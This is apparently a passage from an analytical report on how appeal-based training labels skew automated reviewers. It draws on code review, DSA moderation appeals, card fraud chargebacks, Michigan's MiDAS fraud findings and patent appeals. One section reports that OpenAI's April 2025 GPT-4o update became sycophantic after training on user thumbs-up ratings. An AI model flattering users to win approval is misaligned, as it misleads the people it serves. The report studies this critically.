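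The Tricorder team at Google usually responded to the clicks by working with a check's author to repair it, rather than suppressing it automatically. Google also moved away from letting individuals customise their warnings. Objective-C programmers had been hiding all the results from one tool. Once they began reporting problems instead, Google discovered that the tool was applying its C++ checks to their files, and fixed the error.

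Google also had evidence that didn't depend on clicks. Before adding a check, people inspected a sample of its warnings on existing code. After adding it, they could count the violations remaining across the company's code, and for one check the number fell sharply. Counting violations this way is harder with a language model, which has no fixed list of patterns to count.

More recent evidence is indirect. In a survey, Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with pull requests. Time spent on unwanted comments could be one reason, but the survey doesn't establish that. Posting fewer comments may well be better when people have stopped reading them, but a team that already reads most comments has less to gain from suppressing them and may lose useful warnings.

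### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows a risk of using approval as a training signal. In April 2025, the company released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

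Loker blames the ratings alone, which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days. The trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. A code-review company takes a similar risk if it trains on whether developers act on comments and then judges the result by the same measure.

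Users can rate any answer, and their ratings can affect training without anyone judging whether they are right, whereas a decider can reject an appeal. The GPT-4o update is therefore evidence about the danger of training on unreviewed approval, not about training on decided appeals.

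## What content moderation data show

Social media platforms rule on appeals rather than just counting dismissals, and in the European Union they must publish the results. These results help test a weak assumption in the argument so far, that nobody contests a miss. Article 20 of the DSA also lets reporters appeal. If they appealed as often and as successfully as authors do, a platform would collect labels for its misses as well as for its wrong flags.

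### Reporter appeals on Tumblr and Facebook

Tumblr, a blogging site owned by Automattic, had long let users contest decisions about their own posts and accounts. Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) led the company to let people who report content appeal too, but hardly any of them do.

| Tumblr, 2025 | Affected users, Jan–June | Affected users, July–Dec | Reporters, Jan–June | Reporters, July–Dec |
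|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 7,656 | 8,288 | 161 | 153 |
| Approved | 3,255 | 3,488 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected | 2,960 | 3,935 | 2 | 8 |
| Duplicate | 1,441 | 865 | | |
| Invalid | | | 159 | 144 |

Automattic classes a reporter's appeal as invalid if it doesn't contest a decision on an earlier report, for example because it reports something new. Only nine of the 153 appeals from reporters in the second half of 2025 were valid. Affected users won 42% of their appeals in that period. Across both halves of 2025, Tumblr reversed 6,743 decisions for affected users and one for a reporter.

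Facebook is very different. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Who complained | Complaints | Decisions changed | Share changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authors of removed posts | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Reporters of posts left up | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |
| Authors, on legal grounds | 10,141 | 4,133 | 41% |
| Reporters, on legal grounds | 6,296 | 2,687 | 43% |

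The percentages are approximate because some of the changed decisions stem from complaints in an earlier period. Reporters as well as flagged parties appeal on Facebook in Europe, and reporters brought 46% of the complaints about ordinary posts. But they rarely won and obtained only about a fifth of the changes, so an operator training on those changes would get about four corrected wrong flags for every corrected miss.

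Many reporters probably object to posts they dislike but the rules allow. Meta's reviewers may also be reluctant to remove a post that a colleague or a model has already passed. The totals can't separate these explanations, but the results for legal complaints, where reporters succeed as often as authors, suggest that the reporting route matters. In *Rights without reach*, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, found that it takes at least 15 clicks to report a threat on Facebook as illegal, compared with five to report it under the platform's own rules. The longer route presumably puts off people with weak cases, much as the Reddit form did, and some people with good ones.

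Reporters do worst with advertising and other business content. They complained 306,193 times, and Meta removed 803 items, or 0.3%.

Publishing one reversal rate for everybody hides this difference. For ordinary Facebook posts, the combined rate would be 23%, which matches neither group's rate. Maynard's compilation of the first reports in the EU's common format has only combined rates, although the format, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, has separate rows for complaints about removals and complaints about decisions not to act on a notice. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to start collecting data this way on 1 July 2025.

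The new rows may still leave out most reporter appeals because they cover only formal notices of illegal content. Facebook users filed 653,888 of those notices in the first half of 2025, but reporters made almost three times as many complaints about ordinary posts. Most of those complaints must therefore have followed ordinary reports under Facebook's own rules.

### Which removals authors contest

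Authors contested about 9% of Facebook's removals, compared with 15% in the invented example. That average conceals large differences between rules.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Share contested | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 3% | 94% |
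| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% |

The cybersecurity row shows how rule A, which trains only on appealed cases, could go wrong. Meta restored nearly everything that users contested in this category, so a reviewer trained on those outcomes would learn that such items are almost always acceptable. But the restored items amount to about 2.5% of the removals. Nobody contested the other 97%, perhaps because people who spread malicious links in bulk don't bother to appeal, while people who lose a harmless link do.

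For hateful conduct, the same training would make the reviewer stricter or leave it unchanged, since 88% of the contested removals stood. A single appeal programme can therefore make a reviewer more lenient on one rule and stricter on another.

Appeals over hateful conduct and bullying have a high failure rate, but the people who lose them may have appealed in good faith because they didn't know the rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a short course that lets users clear a first, less serious violation from their record. Nearly half of those who answered a question about it had not known the rule they broke.

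### Outside rulings on posts left up

The appeals that reporters lost don't prove that the platforms were right to leave the posts up, because the platforms decided those appeals themselves. The DSA's independent dispute bodies provide an outside check. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, compares each decision with the platform's own rules, but its rulings aren't binding.

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but in 7,378 of them it never assessed the post. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default. Such a ruling penalises the platform for not cooperating and doesn't show whether its original decision was correct.

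The last column of the table shows the bounds explained in the earlier section on appeal statistics. They are calculated by assuming first that all the platform's decisions in the default cases were correct, and then that all of them were mistakes.

| Dispute | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Default rulings | Possible share of wrong decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts removed | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 | 17% to 84% |
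| Posts left up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 | 41% to 75% |
| Accounts suspended | about 130 | 35% | about 5,000 | 1% to 98% |

Disputes about posts left up have the narrowest range because the post is usually still online. If the platform sends nothing, the Centre's staff can follow the link and judge the post themselves.

Counting the default rulings as errors would raise the Centre's overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Default rulings probably also account for part of the 85.5% in Maynard's compilation of out-of-court disputes. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that 66% of decisions on restricted content at User Rights, a German dispute body, rested on missing information, and that nearly all of these favoured the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they know the figures well but also have an interest in showing that its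 work is needed.

Because of the mix of cases, the figures of 63% and 52% are weak evidence that platforms err more often by leaving posts up than by removing them. Two-thirds of the reviewed disputes about posts left up concerned hate speech, where the Centre disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. For all other posts left up, the rate was just under half. Among these, the Centre disagreed most often on suspected scams (80% of 45 cases), but it overturned only 31% of decisions on alleged misinformation and none of the 19 on restricted goods.

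Comparing decisions under the same rule is fairer. For hate speech, the Centre overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. But three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up. They chose their cases to document hatred that platforms had missed, whereas an author contesting a removal can dispute only the post that the platform took down.

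These disputes also cannot provide a miss rate, however carefully the Centre decides them. In the invented example, the reviewer passes 95,000 items, of which 500 are misses. Suppose campaigners dispute 100 passed items, and 63 are real violations. The overturn rate is 63%, although only about 0.5% of all passed items are misses. If the reviewer had missed 5,000 violations, the campaigners could have brought the same 100 disputes and won the same 63.

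The rulings show that some violating posts stay up even after someone reports them. The Centre found about 1,350 such cases, some of them in disputes brought by the Slovak group digiQ. Those disputes were mostly about Slovak-language hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. This looks like a weakness in one language, and authors' appeals would never reveal such a cluster.

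Platforms seldom act on these corrections. The Centre sent more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. A platform that rejects a ruling is unlikely to use it as a training label.

### Complaints that fail or never start

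To test the reporting side, HateAid reported 301 items on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers considered all of them very likely to be illegal. HateAid also made 134 complaints about the platforms' responses, which succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

HateAid acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It found the items through manual searches and from people who came to it for help. The 2025 figure probably amounts to only six or seven successful complaints. The lawyers also judged the items by the law, not by the platform rules that Appeals Centre Europe applies.

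Even with a larger sample, a falling success rate for complaints would be hard to interpret, because platforms also changed what they removed after a first report. On TikTok, removals after a first report rose from 26% to 46%, while the success rate of complaints fell from 19% to zero. If TikTok had started removing the clear cases after the first report, only the doubtful ones would have remained for complaints. The same may be true of Instagram, where first removals rose from 29% to 40% and the success rate of complaints fell from 33% to zero.

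That explanation doesn't work for Facebook, where both rates fell. The share of items removed after a first report fell from 65% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, and the success rate of complaints fell from 37.5% to 6%. HateAid notes that the fall coincided with Meta relaxing its hateful conduct rules in January 2025. Looser platform rules shouldn't protect posts that break the law, but reviewers who check the platform's rules first could well become more lenient towards illegal posts too.

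Many people who report content never reach the complaint stage. YouTube offers no complaint procedure for reported comments, and it sent HateAid no decision on 48% of HateAid's reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. X doesn't accept complaints about ordinary reports under its own rules. The European Commission's provisional view, as described in Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, is that users struggle to explain to Meta why they disagree or to support an appeal with evidence. Meta denies breaking the law and points to changes it has made to its tools.

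A low number of successful reporter appeals is therefore weak evidence that a platform misses little.

### Fewer wrong removals and more violent content at Meta

If an operator pays attention only to wrong flags, misses should rise. Meta came fairly close to trying this in January 2025, when it set out to reduce mistakes, meaning wrong removals. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistaken, excluding action against large spam attacks.

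Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes to the company's moderation in the United States. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. For less serious violations, it also began to rely more on users' reports before acting. These were policy choices, and Meta's account of them does not mention retraining on appeals. They therefore test what happens when an operator concentrates on reducing wrong flags, but they do not test leniency drift itself.

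Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025 and, in its next quarterly report, that they were down by more than 75%. It is unclear whether these figures refer to the number of mistakes or their share of removals. This matters because Meta was also acting on less content in many policy areas, which reduces the number of mistakes even if the reviewer is no more accurate. Appeals and restored posts also fell, so the appeal record showed only an improvement.

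Meta also measures prevalence, the share of what users see that violates its rules. It estimates this from a sample of views, so the estimate doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook changed as follows.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more violating content, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
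| Q2 2025 | increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how reviewers label the sample |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence was about three times as high at the end of this series as at the start, but the increase can't all be attributed to the changes of January 2025. The strongest evidence that they contributed comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed the rise to "changes we made to reduce mistakes" and mentioned no other cause. Meta had little reason to invent this explanation. Its response included better guidance on enforcement.

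The next figure is much harder to use, because Meta's changes to reviewer training and workflows also altered how reviewers labelled the sample. The difference between the early and later figures therefore includes both real growth and the effect of the labelling change.

Meta attributes the fourth-quarter fall in prevalence to adjustments in detection. It reports that its rate of mistakes stayed about the same, apart from a short period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong flags. Prevalence evidently depends on what Meta does as well as what people post.

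World events, which Meta cited, are a plausible cause of the 2026 rise because prevalence on Instagram went up by the same 0.05 percentage points. A shared change in measurement could also have caused both increases. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, beginning with these reports.

Two further facts count against a simple trade-off between wrong flags and misses. Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of violation after January 2025, although prevalence counts views, so missed posts that few people see hardly affect it. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement, and precision was still around 91%. A better model, unlike a higher threshold, can reduce both kinds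 of error.

Meta's effort to reduce wrong removals probably let more violent content through in the first half of 2025. Its figures don't show how much more, because the reductions in mistakes are for the United States, whereas Meta doesn't limit the prevalence figures to that country, and because there was no comparison group that kept the old thresholds.

### What platforms disclose about training on appeals

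Meta trains its classifiers on human decisions, according to its European report. Reviewers mark which rule an item breaks, and Meta uses these labels to refine its models and its lists of known violations. The labels may well include decisions on appeals, but Meta doesn't describe those as a separate source or report how many it uses.

According to the report, after Meta launches a new AI tool, it tracks how many items the tool acts on, how many appeals come from "the user who posted the content" and how many of those succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may retire the tool or have people label a sample of its recent results. Of these signals, only a drop in the number of actions could point to missed violations. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers, which is a better safeguard if the samples include items that the algorithms passed.

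Meta's published indicator of accuracy is one-sided in the same way. Its "automation overturn rate" is the share of all automated actions, not of appeals, that Meta later reversed. The rate is 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta cautions that some reversals don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed. For Facebook posts, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The reviewer may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may be more likely to appeal.

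The EU's common format has a row for the recall of automated moderation as well as its precision, but a platform can't calculate recall from appeals against removals.

Chen and colleagues' paper remains the clearest statement that TikTok adds labels corrected on appeal to its training data. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could also use dispute bodies' rulings to adjust automated thresholds and train moderators, but they present this as an opportunity, not an existing practice.

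No published study seems to isolate how training on appeals affects how often a moderation system misses violating posts. A platform could measure this by training two versions of the same reviewer, one with the appeal outcomes and one without, and comparing them on randomly chosen posts that people have labelled independently. Meta already does something similar before it launches a new tool. The tool records what action it would take on each post but doesn't act, and human reviewers check the results.

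## Fraud detection, where missed cases can also complain

People who report abusive posts seldom win their appeals, so platforms get few labels for misses. Banks get far more, because victims of missed card fraud usually have money to recover. A bank's records can therefore have the opposite bias from a platform's appeals, with many known misses and few known wrong flags.

### What happens to a card payment

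When someone pays by card, a model scores the payment and the bank approves or blocks it. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may spot the charge and dispute it. A successful dispute can lead to a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant and gives the model's operator an example of fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), an older account by researchers at Booking.com, reports that chargeback notifications take days or weeks to arrive.

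When a bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed the charge. A customer whose legitimate payment is blocked can call the bank, but using another card is easier, and then the bank doesn't learn of its mistake. Tax and colleagues therefore argue that a blocked payment is only a suspected fraud and shouldn't count as a labelled one.

Fraudulent payments that were approved also go missing from the records. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical month in which a payment network like Mastercard handles one million payments, 10,000 of them fraudulent.

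| Stage | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---:|---:|
| All frauds | | 10,000 |
| The bank blocks the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report arrives too late for training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | 200 | 2,300 |

The bank ends up with correct labels for 2,300 of the 6,000 frauds it approved, or 38%. That is a poor record, but the appeals in the earlier moderation example identified none of the misses. The sample also underrepresents small charges that cardholders overlook and frauds at banks that report slowly.

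Waiting longer before training would recover some of the late reports. Chargebacks have a deadline, after which the operator knows no more will come. But fraudsters change their methods, so a model trained only after every dispute has arrived learns about old attacks. Tax and colleagues describe a compromise in which one model learns from investigators' findings, which take minutes to days, and a second learns from slower outside reports.

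### False disputes

Some cardholders forget a purchase and report it as fraud. Others remember it but dispute it to get their money back, which the industry calls friendly fraud. In both cases a legitimate payment is labelled "fraud", and the wrong label pushes the model towards strictness, whereas insincere appeals against flags push it towards leniency.

Even uncommon false disputes can do damage, because real fraud is rare. Dhama's example follows only the real frauds, so it leaves out disputes over good purchases. If one in every thousand of the 990,000 good payments led to a false dispute in time for training, the operator would have 990 wrong "fraud" labels beside the 2,300 correct ones, and 30% of its fraud examples would be good payments.

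Merchants can contest a dispute, for example with proof of delivery. The decider then hears from both sides, which seldom happens in an appeal against a flag. However, the extra rounds take time, and Dhama lists them among the reasons why labels are not ready by the training date. Dhama's method for correcting the labels does not cover deliberately false disputes, which the paper leaves to future work. It models how banks pass on fraud reports, and customers who invent fraud have different incentives.

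### Who notices each mistake

Card payments are unusual in having a victim who can identify the missed fraud. The next table compares them with other decisions.

| Decision | Who learns of missed fraud | Who learns of a wrong flag | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The cardholder, from the statement | The customer, when the payment fails | Both, but the customer can simply pay another way |
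| Opening a bank account | The bank, once someone misuses the account | The applicant | The applicant, who can also try another bank |
| Marketplace seller ban | Buyers who receive nothing or an obvious fake | The seller | The seller over the ban, buyers over their own orders |
| Insurance claim | Usually nobody | The claimant | The claimant |
| Unemployment benefit | Usually nobody | The claimant, if the notice arrives | The claimant |

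In insurance and benefits, much as in content moderation, most objections come from the flagged party, so a model that learns from successful appeals will mostly learn to flag fewer claims.

A marketplace operator hears about only some of the fraudulent sellers it fails to ban. A buyer whose phone never arrives will complain, but one who receives a convincing counterfeit may be happy with it. Buyers who do complain ask for a refund rather than a review of the decision to let the seller trade, so their claims won't appear in the operator's appeal records. The operator could still use those claims to find sellers it should have banned.

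As in moderation, the direction of drift also depends on how the operator labels the cases nobody complains about. For a bank, these include most of the payments it blocked.

### Blocked applications relabelled as fraud

One option is to label every blocked case as fraud. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this common practice and simulate its effects using more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Account openings differ from card payments in many ways, but in both, a block hides whether the case was fraud.

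In each of four rounds, the researchers trained a model on past applications, set its threshold on the next month's data and measured its errors on the month after that. They moved forward a month between rounds. The first round used correct labels. In later rounds, the "fraud" labels used for training and setting the threshold covered the real frauds that earlier models had missed and everything that earlier models had blocked.

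The researchers set the threshold so that the model would block 5% of the applications labelled as good, a limit that banks usually require to avoid driving customers away. The model always met this target on the operator's own data, but the share of good applications it blocked, measured against the true labels, roughly tripled between the first round and the last. For older applicants, it rose from 8% to 30%. The paper gives 15% in both rounds for younger applicants, which is probably a misprint because it contradicts the paper's statement that the rates tripled.

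For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and the first model blocks 500 of the frauds and 4,950 (5%) of the good applications. The operator labels every blocked application "fraud" and later discovers the 500 frauds that got through. It now has 5,950 "fraud" labels, and 83% of them are wrong.

The second model learns to block the same kinds of good applications. Because these are now labelled as fraud, they don't count towards the 5% allowance, and the model can block another 5% of the remaining good applications. The true share of good applications blocked rises to 9.75%, then to 14.3% in the third round and 18.5% in the fourth. These figures assume that each model blocks everything the previous model would have blocked, so they are close to a worst case when the mix of applications stays the same. In the real data, the mix changed from month to month, and that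 alone pushed the first round above 5%.

This is worse than counting every unappealed flag as right in the earlier moderation example, because the fixed allowance permits more wrong blocks at every retraining. The moderation reviewer kept its wrong flags, but training didn't encourage it to add new ones.

An operator could notice the problem from the total number of blocks, which more than triples in this calculation. But going by its own labels, the operator could explain the increase as a wave of fraud that the model was catching.

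Pombal and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each age group, so that both groups appeared to have the same error rate. The true rates still tended to diverge. Discarding the oldest data seemed to reduce the difference between the apparent and true error rates, but it increased the difference between age groups.

The simulation covers only four rounds and one dataset. No rejected applicants object and no investigators check the blocks, though either kind of correction would slow the drift. I expect drift in the same direction elsewhere, because the arithmetic depends on the relabelling and the fixed allowance, not on anything specific to bank accounts.

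Leaving blocked cases out of the training data avoids the false labels, but if the bank blocks a type of fraud every time, a model trained only on recent data gets no new examples of it and may stop detecting it. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether they still fail. Fraudsters would therefore find the gap, and the bank would learn the pattern again from the resulting disputes, at some expense. But the bank won't discover that the model is wrongly blocking good payments unless customers object or it lets a few blocked payments through at random.

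### Borrowing evidence from allowed payments

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) describe a system that looks for wrong blocks without waiting for customers to object, and test it on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5, and the system blocks anything rated 4 or 5. Rules can then block some payments rated 3 or release some rated 4. Once a week, a second language-model agent studies past outcomes and proposes new rules, which an ordinary program checks against the data before they take effect.

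The program has better evidence for rules that block payments than for rules that release them. Missed frauds lead to disputes, so it can check directly whether a new blocking rule would have caught them. It has no outcomes for the payments it blocked. To decide which of those to release, it looks at allowed payments rated 3 that share certain features with the blocked ones. At least 20 of these must have known outcomes, and their fraud rate, with a margin for chance, must be lower than that of the payments the model normally blocks.

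The weakness is that the model did not assign its 4s at random, so two payments can match on every feature in the rule and the one with the higher rating may still be riskier.

Tan and colleagues could test the substitute because Coinbase's existing system had allowed all 16,140 payments in the test data, so the true outcome was available even for payments that SR-Fraud would have blocked. They chose the release rules once with the substitute and once with the true outcomes. Both methods picked the same family of payments in every weekly cycle, but the rules chosen with the substitute released a slightly broader range. The system therefore blocked 6.08% of payments instead of 6.55%, and its recall was 2.7 percentage points lower.

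By those percentages, the substitute released about 75 more payments, of which about 22 (29%) were fraudulent, compared with 5% of the whole test set. It therefore erred towards leniency in this test, although Tan and colleagues describe it as conservative. This is what one would expect if payments rated 4 are riskier than similar ones rated 3. On live traffic, a smaller share of the extra released payments would be fraudulent, because the test set contains every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments.

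The test also leaves out the payments that Coinbase's existing system had blocked, which were presumably the most suspicious. It is decent evidence that allowed payments can stand in for moderately suspicious ones, but it doesn't show whether they can stand in for payments that no system has let through.

SR-Fraud's blocking rules are also harder to remove than to add, because a rule that blocks matching payments prevents the outcomes that could prove it wrong. Over nine weeks, versions using three different language models added a total of 39 blocking rules and retired two. However, the system didn't become much stricter overall. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the block rate was 6.08% with the rules and 5.97% without them. With the other two models, the rules lowered the block rate, presumably because the releases outweighed the new blocks.

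Delay limits what any such system can learn from complaints. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 frauds. The test released outcomes only after two weeks, so it ended before SR-Fraud could learn from any of them. The language model still caught far more of the attack than a conventional model, even one retrained monthly, because it compared each payment with the customer's recent behaviour.

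### Michigan's unappealed fraud findings

Few organisations recheck flags that nobody contested. Michigan did so on a large scale after its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from appeals, so the case is evidence about how reliably the lack of an appeal indicates a correct flag, but not about retraining.

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with employers' records. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which takes its facts mainly from the plaintiffs' complaint, MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over each quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If that person truthfully reported no income for a later week, the records would seem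 to conflict. According to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS automatically found fraud in such cases.

The state later reviewed fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Unappealed cases | Reversed on review |
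|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

An operator who treated silence as agreement would have labelled all 62,784 cases "fraud", and about 44,000 of those labels would have been wrong. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the same totals. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

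Investigators seem to have helped, but a 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The cases they received may also have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure their contribution.

The plaintiffs' account suggests why so many wrongly accused people stayed silent. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years and sent its questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days was found to have committed fraud. Some letters went to old addresses or were never sent, and people had 30 days to appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, said she did not learn of a 2014 accusation until she applied for benefits again in 2015.

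Appeals did contain a warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. By the agency's count, appeals had resolved 4,955 cases from the review period, about 7% of the total.

These figures allow a rough check of the earlier formula. Suppose the 92% applies to those 4,955 cases and every finding the judges did not affirm was wrong. The appeals alone would be consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 7% to 99%. Adding the state's review puts it at about 72%. Wrongly accused people would have been between four and five times as likely to appeal as rightly accused ones (9.4% compared with 2.1%). The overturn rate overstated the error rate, but assuming that the 93% who did not appeal were all rightly accused would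 have understated it by much more.

The estimate is rough because a dismissal or a modified decision doesn't always mean the finding was wrong, and the audit may have covered a different period. The agency also reviewed its own decisions, under new leadership and after a lawsuit. It had to pay refunds for each reversal, but it also had a strong interest in showing that it had corrected its mistakes.

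A reversed fraud finding did not necessarily mean that the claim had been correct. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency states that in most reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Such a case needs two labels, one for the overpayment and one for intent. If an operator recorded it only as "acceptable", a model would learn to overlook real overpayments.

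*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives an interim count in which 72% of 6,872 reversals involved wages averaged over a whole quarter. The agency reversed these fraud findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain. Some of the reversals therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence, and "unclear" would be a safer training label for them.

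The review covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so it did not look for fraud among the claims that the program had passed.

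## Patent and benefit decisions, where only refused applicants appeal

In Michigan, one-sided appeals left thousands of wrong decisions in place but did not change the rules that MiDAS followed. In American patent law, they may have changed the rules as well.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. If the US Patent and Trademark Office refuses an application, the inventor can appeal, first within the office and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. If the office grants the patent, nobody appeals, because the applicant is the only party to the case and has won. A refusal corresponds to a reviewer's flag, and granting an invalid patent corresponds to a miss.

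### Masur's argument

Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, argues that this arrangement makes the office too lenient and gradually loosens the law. The argument has six steps:

1. Refused applicants can appeal to the court, but nobody can appeal a grant.
2. The office's managers dislike appeals, and especially reversals.
3. The office therefore grants any application that the court might plausibly allow, and refuses mainly those that fail under current law.
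4. The court upholds most of these refusals, which leaves the law unchanged.
5. Now and then the court reverses one, and the ruling becomes a precedent that widens what inventors can patent.
6. The office loosens its own standard to keep its safety margin, and the cycle repeats.

The second step relies on officials' ordinary motives. A reversal embarrasses senior officials, and even an appeal the office wins uses fee income that could pay for examiners. Officials also have little personal stake in rules the court wrote. They can't grant every application, because Congress, the president and the patent community would object.

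The fifth step depends on the Federal Circuit's practice of usually hearing cases in panels of three. Its judges disagree about how generous patent law should be. Suppose four of a court's 12 judges would allow a particular invention. The applicant would lose before the full court, but would win before a randomly chosen panel 24% of the time, because that is how often at least two of the four would be on it. If only two judges would allow the invention, the chance is 5%, and if only one would, it is zero. Masur therefore expects panels to stop widening the law once it allows everything the second most permissive judge would accept. The expansion could continue if new precedents also change what judges regard as normal.

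Granted patents reach the court when their owners sue someone for infringement, but this happens rarely and late. In 2010 the office granted more than 1,100 patents for every such case that the court decided, and litigated patents were on average 8.6 years old at the time of decision. Masur also argues that these cases don't shift the law in either direction. The two sides usually settle when the outcome is obvious, so the remaining disputes should lie close to the legal boundary, about equally on both sides. A 1998 study found that the court upheld 52% of the patents whose validity it judged.

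Masur notes that the court reversed only 11.8% of the patent office's decisions from 1997 to 2010, compared with about 20% in civil appeals generally, as evidence that the office refuses mainly hopeless applications. But an office that decided well would also have a low reversal rate.

A 2009 change in patent office policy is more telling. In 2008 the Federal Circuit had ruled that a patentable process must either be tied to a particular machine or transform something physical. At first the office refused processes that needed only an ordinary computer. In July 2009 it began to allow them, although the court had not told it to. This fits Masur's account of an office that grants when in doubt, but it doesn't show that appeals had widened the law.

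The office's quality checks can't settle the question. The office reported that a random sample of examiners' decisions was highly accurate, but Masur points out that outsiders don't know what standard the checkers applied. If that standard is too lenient, examiners who follow it will pass the check.

### Ouellette's count of court rulings

If Masur is right, the rulings that changed the law should be among those that reversed refusals. Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, tested this on all 324 published Federal Circuit rulings on patentability from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010. Only 25 overturned a refusal by the office. The court reversed the refusal of an application in nine of these and set the refusal aside for the office to reconsider in another nine. In the other seven, it reversed or set aside a refusal the office had made after re-examining a granted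 patent.

Courts and other writers had cited these 25 rulings 70 times on average, compared with 149 for the whole set, and the difference remained after Ouellette adjusted for the rulings' age. Most of the 25 depended on facts, such as an examiner's misreading of an earlier patent. Five of the nine outright reversals were not binding precedents, and no court had cited them. The ruling that most clearly set a wider rule concerned a minor point about design patents.

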